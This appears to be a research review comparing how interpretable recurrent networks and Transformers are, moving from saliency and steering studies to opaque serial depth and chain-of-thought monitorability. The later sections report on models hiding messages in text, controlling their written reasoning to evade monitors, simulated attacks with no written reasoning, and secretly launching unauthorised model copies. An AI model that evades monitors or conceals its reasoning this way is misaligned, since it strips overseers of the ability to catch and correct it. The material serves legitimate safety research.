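They checked whether the scores favoured the right nouns. If a model predicts a plural verb after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the plural noun "companies" should score higher than "U.S." and "Europe". If it predicts a singular verb, "U.S." and "Europe" should score higher than "companies". Two of the test sets applied the same idea to the gender of pronouns. The table shows how often the scores passed this check.

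| Test set | Plain gradient, LSTM | Plain gradient, Transformer | SmoothGrad, LSTM | SmoothGrad, Transformer | Integrated, LSTM | Integrated, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, natural sentences | 45% | 55% | 78% | 84% | 82% | 73% |
| Number, constructed sentences | 30% | 72% | 95% | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Gender, long documents | 29% | 67% | 80% | 96% | 59% | 83% |
| Gender, constructed sentences | 40% | 78% | 98% | 99% | 88% | 81% |

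The Transformer did better on all four sets with the plain gradient and on three with SmoothGrad, but the LSTM did better on three with integrated gradients. The choice of method therefore matters as much as the architecture. Similarly, the Transformer's clear lead in Meister and colleagues' comparison of attention weights disappeared under a different measure of word importance.

The long documents give the best evidence of a real difference. On these, the two models chose the expected gender about equally often (73% and 76%), so the Transformer's lead is less likely to be due to greater skill. Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients fade as they pass back through many recurrent steps, much as a stored value fades when a forget gate stays below 1. But a faded gradient could be accurate if the LSTM really does rely less on distant words.

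They ran two further tests of whether the scores were faithful. In one, they replaced nouns with similar ones, such as "nun" with "woman", which shouldn't change how the model reaches its answer. With each model's best method, the LSTM's scores were more stable on sentences about number (correlations of about 0.7, against 0.6 for the Transformer), and the two models' scores were about equally stable on gender.

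In the other test, they trained a shallower copy of each model to imitate the original, then compared the copy's scores with the original's. The correlations were 0.57 to 0.69 for the Transformer, using SmoothGrad, and 0.25 to 0.55 for the LSTM, using integrated gradients. The Transformer's correlations were higher even though its copy had 61% fewer parameters than the original, while the LSTM's had about 20% fewer. But a copy can learn a different procedure, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

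The shallower copies also showed that such rankings are fragile. Ding and Koehn also tested a quasi-recurrent network, a faster relative of the LSTM, which did much worse than the LSTM on the constructed sentences about number. Its pass rate with integrated gradients was 80% with four layers but 98% in the three-layer copy, a larger difference than most of the gaps between the LSTM and the Transformer. Ding and Koehn therefore warn against generalising from one configuration to others.

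### Do different methods give the same answer?

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) measured how well five explanation methods agreed when explaining the same predictions. They applied the methods to the small BiLSTM classifier from Jain and Wallace's study and to DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT pretrained on a large amount of text. The models classified the sentiment of reviews and the relation between two sentences.

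The average τ between methods was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. This means that, ignoring ties, two methods put a random pair of words in the same order about 71% of the time for the BiLSTM and 55% for DistilBERT, compared with 50% by chance. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) also reports low agreement, especially for a Transformer.

DistilBERT was more accurate than the BiLSTM on every task, by as much as 11 percentage points. But the gap in agreement remained on the two sets of film reviews, where the models' accuracies were within 2 percentage points of each other. On IMDB, the τ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a blank input, was 0.73 for the BiLSTM and 0.14 for DistilBERT. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, but depth, size and pretraining might. Attention agreed with the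 other methods about equally in both models, with an average τ of 0.18 for the BiLSTM's raw attention weights and 0.17 for DistilBERT's attention rollout.

Neely and colleagues reject the idea that agreement measures the quality of an explanation. Two rankings can differ and both be faithful, for instance when two words contradict each other and neither matters more. They are right that low agreement doesn't show that all the methods fail on DistilBERT. But low agreement makes DistilBERT harder to interpret in practice, because an analyst who gets conflicting rankings has to work out which to trust.

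### Tests with a known answer

With natural text, nobody knows for certain which words a model used, so Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated artificial data in which they knew where the useful information was. A typical example had 50 measurements at each of 50 time steps. Most were noise, but in one region the researchers added a constant for one class and subtracted it for the other. They trained LSTMs, Transformers and convolutional networks on 70 such datasets and reported results for models with over 95% accuracy, but they don't give the models' sizes.

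One study tested saliency methods by replacing the highest-scoring measurements with fresh noise and tracking the model's accuracy. If the scores are right, accuracy should fall faster than when the scores are random. For the LSTM, none of the methods showed a clear difference between real and random scores. The study concluded that LSTMs are very hard to interpret with such methods.

The methods had problems on the other architectures too, where they usually found the right time steps but marked almost every measurement at those steps as important. Masking is also an imperfect test. In some datasets over a third of the measurements carried the signal, so a model can lose many important inputs and still have enough left to choose the right class.

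A failed saliency test may also reflect the method more than the network. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) used networks that were as transparent as possible because Hao set every weight by hand. One task was to decide whether a string contains "a" followed later by "b", or any of three similar pairs. Hao built two LSTMs that solve it perfectly. One counts symbols and completed pairs in its cells, and the other imitates a finite automaton.

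Hao then repeatedly deleted the symbol with the highest score and recalculated the scores until no pair was left. When the scores are better, fewer symbols have to be deleted.

| Method | Share deleted, counting LSTM | Share deleted, automaton LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, not multiplied by the input | 98% | 96% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 96% |
| Integrated gradients | 48% | 95% |
| Passing the output score back layer by layer | 64% | 96% |
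| Replacing one symbol with zeros | 62% | 53% |
| Random order | 96% | 96% |
| Best possible order | 43% | 43% |

Integrated gradients was nearly perfect on one LSTM and useless on the other, although both produce the same output for every string. An analyst doesn't know in advance which kind of design a trained network has learned.

Another of Hao's LSTMs uses a stack to predict the next closing bracket. All three gradient methods gave it blank heatmaps, because its tanh functions had levelled off so far that the gradients were practically zero. The same could happen in trained LSTMs whose gates are nearly fully open or closed. Hao didn't test any Transformers, so the results don't favour either architecture. They do suggest that Ismail and colleagues found a weakness of saliency methods on LSTMs, rather than showing that LSTMs are opaque.

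### Adding attention, or taking recurrence away

Comparing networks that differ in only a few parts removes some of these complications. In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) compared a two-layer LSTM with a network that adds attention to LSTM layers of the same width, 650 units. The second network, which isn't a Transformer, has a single attention head and some feed-forward and normalising layers. They trained both designs on English and on Dutch Wikipedia text, and the networks with attention had about 5% lower perplexity.

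The researchers used contextual decomposition, which splits every internal value into β, the part due to one chosen word, and γ, the part due to everything else. For functions such as tanh, it divides the output using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what each part adds over every possible order of adding them. If β and γ are both 1, the output is tanh(2), or 0.96. β contributes tanh(1), or 0.76, if it is added first, and the remaining 0.20 if it is added second. Its share is the average, 0.48, and γ gets the same.

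The test was whether a subject such as "boys" contributes more to the verb that agrees with it ("greet") than to the one that doesn't ("greets"). These are averages over ten kinds of sentence for each number:

| Subject | LSTM | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|
| English, singular | 93% | 95% |
| English, plural | 58% | 9% |
| Dutch, singular | 72% | 72% |
| Dutch, plural | 72% | 46% |

When the English subject was plural, both networks ranked the correct verb above the incorrect one about 92% of the time. But the decomposition of the network with attention nearly always showed the plural subject favouring the singular verb. An analyst who trusted this decomposition would conclude that the network got the verb right despite the subject's influence.

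The LSTM's advantage may come from a decomposition method that suits LSTM operations better. To cover attention, Kersten and colleagues had to extend the method to softmax, where they didn't average over orders. Instead, they gave β the value softmax(β) and γ the remainder. Softmax turns a list of zeros into equal weights, so a word with no effect on the attention scores would still get credit for a full set of equal weights. They used a similar rule for the normalising layers, and they recommend checking the result with other methods.

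Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, removed parts instead. They studied a recurrent encoder and decoder with no attention, the same network with attention added, and a version with attention but no recurrence, which receives position encodings instead. The recurrent cells were LSTMs, GRUs or a similar type. The researchers wrote each hidden state as a sum:

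h = average state at this position + average effect of this word + remainder

Since an attention score is the product of a decoder state and an encoder state, it splits into nine terms. In a simple task, the networks had to translate letters into numbers one by one, such as "B, A, C" into "2, 1, 3". Both networks with attention solved it in the same way, and one of the nine terms was enough to explain their attention:

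1. At step 2, the position part of the decoder state lines up with the position part of the second encoder state, so the decoder attends there.
2. The word part of that encoder state represents "A".
3. This part points in the same direction as the output weights for "1", so the network produces "1".

When the task was to give the numbers in reverse order, the decoder's path through the positions ran in the opposite direction. Position hardly mattered for sorting letters, where a term involving the encoder's word part determined the attention.

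The network without attention also learned to translate the letters, but the sum explained little about it. Its state has to hold several letters at once, so most of the important information was in the remainder. The networks with attention were clearly easier to explain, but the test favours them because the method isolates the current word and its position, while a recurrent state holds mostly information about earlier words. The version without recurrence also had no self-attention, so its encoder never combined information from different words, unlike the layers of a real Transformer. On harder tasks, including translation from English to French, parts of the explanation still held, but both networks with attention needed additional mechanisms.

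### Do Transformer tools work on Mamba and RWKV?

Modern recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV can be compared with Transformers of much more similar size and ability, but they are not LSTMs. Their layers add their outputs to a residual stream, as Transformer layers do, so tools designed for that stream need little change. The success of these tools on Mamba therefore doesn't show that they would work on an ordinary LSTM.

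*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, a paper from EleutherAI, compares a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters with BTLM, a Transformer of about 3 billion. Both models had been trained on the same text, and the researchers fine-tuned both on the same chat data. They then tried to steer the models towards or away from seven behaviours, such as refusing requests or resisting being shut down. To get a steering vector, they averaged a model's activations over answers that show the behaviour and subtracted the average over answers that don't. Adding this vector to the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in the Transformer. An RWKV model of 7 billion parameters also responded less than Llama 2 to steering on some behaviours, but more consistently across layers.

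A recurrent model can be steered through its state as well as its residual stream. The researchers computed a state vector from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it to RWKV's state once, just before the model answered an English request for a story about dogs. RWKV wrote the story in French. To steer through the residual stream, they would normally add a vector at every new token, but a change to the state carries forward by itself. Steering through both had only slightly more effect than steering through one, perhaps because changing the stream also changes the state. The experiment shows that the state influences the language of the output, but it doesn't show what else the state contains.

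Probes for suppressed knowledge also worked on both architectures. For each of eleven tasks, the researchers fine-tuned the models to give systematically wrong answers when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correct ones when "Alice" appeared. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested whether these recovered the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.71 for Mamba and 0.67 for the Transformer across tasks and probe types. In both models, the probes were at chance on two of the arithmetic tasks. A detector for the "Bob" mode worked slightly better on the Transformer (0.81 to 0.85, depending on the probe, against 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba).

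The tuned lens also worked on Mamba and RWKV, where it predicted the next token better than the logit lens did. Its predictions improved in deeper layers, as in Transformers. Mamba's early layers gave worse predictions than those of the other models. The researchers think this is because Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, which makes the lens show the current token instead of the next one.

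Circuit tracing takes more adaptation. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for a Mamba counterpart to the circuit that chooses names in GPT-2. They tested a model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers on prompts with three names, such as "Anna, Ben and Carl went to the shop. Carl and Anna gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Ben". The model answered correctly about 96% of the time.

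To find where the names move between positions, the researchers used patching to stop every layer from passing on information specific to the prompt. They then restored the layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first. This layer has a mechanism that mixes neighbouring tokens, which shifts each name one position forward before the layer's recurrent state stores it. The state therefore takes in "Anna" at the comma after the name. When the researchers subtracted a name's average vector at that point and added another name's, the model favoured the new name more than 95% of the time.

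A whole layer is a much larger unit than a head, so an explanation involving one Mamba layer isn't necessarily simpler than GPT-2's circuit of 26 heads. The account of Mamba is also less complete. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know why the names shift, what the earlier layers contribute (layer 15 was also needed every time), or how later layers turn the result into an answer. They also found that about half of Mamba's layers could be removed with little loss of accuracy, as in GPT-2 small.

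### Who came out ahead

None of these tests compares an LSTM with a Transformer that is known to match it in both size and accuracy.

| Test | Recurrent model | Attention model | Match in size and accuracy | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right nouns score highest (Ding and Koehn) | LSTM | Transformer | Neither | Depends on the method; Transformer on long documents |
| Scores stable when nouns change (Ding and Koehn) | LSTM | Transformer | Neither | LSTM on number, even on gender |
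| Scores stable in a shallower copy (Ding and Koehn) | LSTM | Transformer | Neither | Transformer |
| Explanation methods agree (Neely and colleagues) | BiLSTM with attention | DistilBERT | Accuracy close on the two sets of film reviews only | BiLSTM |
| Masking important measurements (Ismail and colleagues) | LSTM | Transformer | Both above 95% accuracy, sizes not given | Not the LSTM, which did no better than random |
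| Subject supports the right verb (Kersten and colleagues) | LSTM | LSTM with one attention head | Same LSTM width, perplexity within about 5% | LSTM |
| Splitting states into position and word (Aitken and colleagues) | Recurrent network | Same network with attention, or attention alone | Same basic design | Attention |
| Steering (*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*) | Mamba | BTLM | Similar size, same training text | Transformer, slightly |
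| Probes for suppressed knowledge (*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*) | Mamba | BTLM | Similar size, same training text | Mamba, slightly |

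## Does recurrence hide reasoning that a Transformer has to write down?

Side-by-side tests of recurrent and attention models mostly examine the network's internals. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before answering a hard question. This text, called a chain of thought, is easier to examine than the internals because people or other models can read it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring it can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only actions and outputs.

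Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that Transformers have to write out their reasoning on hard enough tasks, because they can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before producing a token. A recurrent network could do those steps in its state without writing anything. LSTMs may therefore be harder to interpret than Transformers in this respect, because the state that makes their memory easy to locate may also let them reason for longer without showing it in their output.

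### Why a Transformer runs out of steps

In a Transformer, attention moves information to later positions, but each move also takes it up a layer. In a 60-layer model, a chain of computation can make at most 60 such moves before it reaches the top. To continue, the model has to output a token, which enters the bottom layer as part of the text. In an LSTM, each layer passes its state to the same layer at the next position, so a chain of computation can run through 10,000 tokens without leaving the first layer.

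GPT-2 small carries far more numbers forward than the medium LSTM does, but none of them can re-enter a lower layer. This restriction, rather than the amount of memory, is what limits the Transformer. The Sokoban LSTM is a small example of a network without this restriction. When researchers made its player stand still, the plan in its state kept improving even though the network wrote nothing down.

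Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can do without passing through something people can read. They define it as follows:

1. Write the whole computation, including every token the model generates, as a circuit. Each gate combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as tanh to one number.
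2. Mark the points that people can read. In an ordinary Transformer these are the input and output tokens.
3. Treat each readable point as a function of the readable points before it. The depth of that function is the length of the longest path through its circuit, using whichever circuit makes this path shortest.
4. Take the largest of these depths.

The circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that limit, a shallow but gigantic lookup table could replace any computation.

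Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step, so adding eight numbers in pairs takes three steps. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a total depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a ReLU (2 steps), the second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies a ReLU (4 steps), and the output multiplies and adds four numbers (3 steps).

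### How depth grows with the length of the text

Let L be the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the activation vectors, with logarithms to base 2. Each layer of a Transformer does a fixed number of operations on vectors of length D, and summing D numbers takes log D steps. Attention also sums over T positions, which takes log T steps. A path can cross L layers before it reaches a token, so the depth grows as

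L(log T + log D)

In a recurrent network, a path can go up a layer or along to the next token. It can go up at most L times and along at most T times, and each move costs about log D steps. The depth therefore grows as

(L + T) log D

With 60 layers and vectors of length 4,096, log D is 12. Leaving out the constants, the two formulas give:

| Tokens | Transformer | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
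| 1,000 | 1,318 | 12,720 |
| 10,000 | 1,517 | 120,720 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,916 | about 12 million |

At 10,000 tokens the recurrent network can do about 80 times as many steps in sequence without writing anything readable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculated numerical upper bounds on circuit depth for Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each accepts. The bound is 4,490 steps for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the model with 27 billion. For the larger model, the formula is 11,322 + 20 log T, where T is the length of the text, so making a text 128 times longer adds only 140 steps. Someone might find a shallower circuit for the same model, but finding the shallowest is probably intractable.

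### Does the bound hold for Mamba?

The recurrent formula assumes that the network must compute its states one at a time. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that Mamba doesn't have to. Its updates are linear, so they can be merged in pairs, which covers 10,000 tokens in 14 rounds. Mamba usually runs step by step when it generates text, but this doesn't change its opaque serial depth, which is defined by the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Mamba's depth is only moderately greater than a comparable Transformer's.

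DeltaNets, another linear design, have somewhat more opaque depth. Merging their updates requires multiplying matrices, and each multiplication takes about log D steps. A rough count of L log T log D gives about 9,600 for the example above, well below 120,720. So the Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet layers in today's hybrids add some opaque depth, but it doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues still find the extra depth of Kimi-K3, an open model with a DeltaNet design, somewhat concerning.

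An LSTM's gates are nonlinear, so its updates don't merge in this way and the larger bound applies. A particular LSTM may still compute something shallow. For example, one that tracks the parity of 10,000 bits updates its state 10,000 times, but merging the bits in pairs gives the same answer in 14 rounds. Danieli and colleagues computed all the states of their 7-billion-parameter LSTMs with three rounds of Newton's method, each a linear recurrence. If three rounds reproduce the states closely enough, those models made little use of the sequential depth that their design allows. An LSTM trained to solve long problems in its state might need many more rounds, and would then lose much of the speed that made it practical to train. A recurrent model that trains quickly in parallel can therefore hide only a limited amount of sequential reasoning.

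### Deciding what counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. One is to test whether a person, or a second model standing in for a person, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone. The other is to ask what training optimised that point to do. For example, text that a model learned to produce by imitating people probably means roughly what it appears to mean.

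Sheffield and colleagues turn the second idea into a more specific rule. A point counts only if:

- the model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material there;
- its possible outputs are still limited to that material;
- nobody has changed the model to treat those outputs as some other kind of data.

The result is called NLS depth. Developers can calculate it before training, which helps them decide what to build. The drawback is that a chain of thought still counts as readable even if ordinary training later turns it into gibberish.

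Sheffield and colleagues' gates are more permissive, since any function of two 32-bit numbers counts as one step. Their bound for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters is therefore 1,954, not 4,490, and figures from the two measures shouldn't be compared directly. For a standard Transformer with S tokens and vectors of length d, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L(4 log d + log S + 17)

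with each logarithm rounded up. The 60-layer example comes to 60 × (48 + 14 + 17) = 4,740.

Several proposed designs let a model do more before it writes. A looped Transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before each token. Meta's COCONUT feeds the final hidden state back into the first layer, in place of a token. Abstract chain of thought uses new tokens with no assigned human meaning, and token superposition feeds back a weighted mixture of many tokens. Applying Sheffield and colleagues' rules to the same example gives:

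| Design | Multiplier | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning, any length | 1 | 4,740 |
| Looped Transformer, four loops | 4 | 18,960 |
| COCONUT, abstract chain of thought or token superposition, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 4.74 million |

The depth of open models has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that continued scaling would increase it by about 22% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about 35 years, whereas a switch to COCONUT could produce the same increase at once. Unreadable memory that lasts between conversations is even worse by this measure. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, L, T and D can't bound its depth, because each conversation can add to what the last one stored.

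Depth can also count steps that don't matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a normalising operation on 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 to the model's depth although the operation uses no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

### The dispute over Astra

These measures became a public issue in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new model Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for a looped Transformer. Unlike an LSTM's recurrence, which runs along the text, a looped Transformer's recurrence runs through the layers before each token. Fortune (2026) described the appeal as lower computing costs and the concern as reasoning that never appears in natural language.

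Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the computation in its frontier models, including Astra, has a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, noted that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence, but took the figure to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues are less reassured, because OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

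Raschka objects that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. It adds computation before each token, just as ordinary layers or a larger model would. I think this is right when there are only a few loops, so the number of steps is more informative than the word "recurrent". The argument is less reassuring if developers can easily increase the number of loops later.

### When the hidden states turn out to be readable

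Google's DiffusionGemma shows how much depends on whether people can read the intermediate states. It drafts a block of tokens all at once and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes along the current draft and, for each position, a vector that mixes the tokens it considers likely. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, compared it with the Gemma 4 model on which it is based:

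| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between revisions unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between revisions readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The middle figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions. To test which assumption is better, Engels and colleagues kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% in each vector. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science benchmarks. Even in the first revisions, over 85% of these tokens matched or resembled words at the same position or nearby in the final text.

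They also tested how well a monitor could infer facts about the model's reasoning from its written output. Their score, taken from *Monitoring Monitorability*, was the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, so a monitor that catches 80% of the relevant cases and correctly clears 90% of the others would score 0.72. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same overall. This may be partly because the answers ran over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma writes its blocks in order, as an ordinary model writes tokens.

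The final text can still leave out a necessary step. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In some runs, the model wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it.

Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because its vectors fail their rule. They also doubt that interpretability tools will be able to replace written reasoning as models grow. The two groups agree on the architecture but disagree about whether success at reading the model's states should affect its classification.

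The case against LSTMs depends on the same choice. If people could read an LSTM's whole state after every token, the longest opaque path would run from one state to the next, through 60 layers at about 12 steps each. That is about 720 steps, less than half of the Transformer's 1,517. The argument that recurrence hides reasoning therefore assumes that the state is unreadable, which is reasonable for a large language model today. Researchers have explained a few units in small language LSTMs and much of a Sokoban planner, but they are still far from reading everything that a capable model stores.

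### What a model could do and what it does

Depth limits what a model could work out without writing, but we can't infer from this limit that an LSTM uses its long path, or that a Transformer writes down everything it could. A model can still do a lot in a single pass. Claude, for example, identified the spider and then its number of legs without writing the intermediate step. Sheffield and colleagues accept that models can do some harmful things with little sequential reasoning, but they are more concerned with tasks such as secretly starting an unauthorised copy of a model, which they expect to require a plan that the model develops over many steps.

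Written reasoning may also be unfaithful. The argument shows that information has to pass through the tokens, but not that the tokens mean what they appear to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a Transformer can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that fine-tuning a model to do this would eventually work. But they also cite evidence that current models struggle to evade a monitor when a task requires them to write out their reasoning.

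That evidence may not hold for newer models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports OpenAI's tests of whether models can change their written reasoning when told to. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all, only instructions to software tools. A model that can control its written reasoning won't necessarily use it to deceive, and Astra triggered about half as many serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of internal coding tasks. But the Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models, which leaves less evidence for a monitor that depends on the text.

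Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Architecture is only one possible cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model predicts text more accurately, and also after some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make it easier for a model to control its chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also collects evidence that models that predict text better tend to be more capable without written reasoning.

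A Transformer can therefore become harder to monitor without any recurrence along the text. More capable models may get more done within the same number of steps, or learn to skip steps that earlier models had to write out. The limit on depth still matters for problems that need more sequential steps than one pass allows, but nobody knows how many of the tasks that worry safety researchers need that many.
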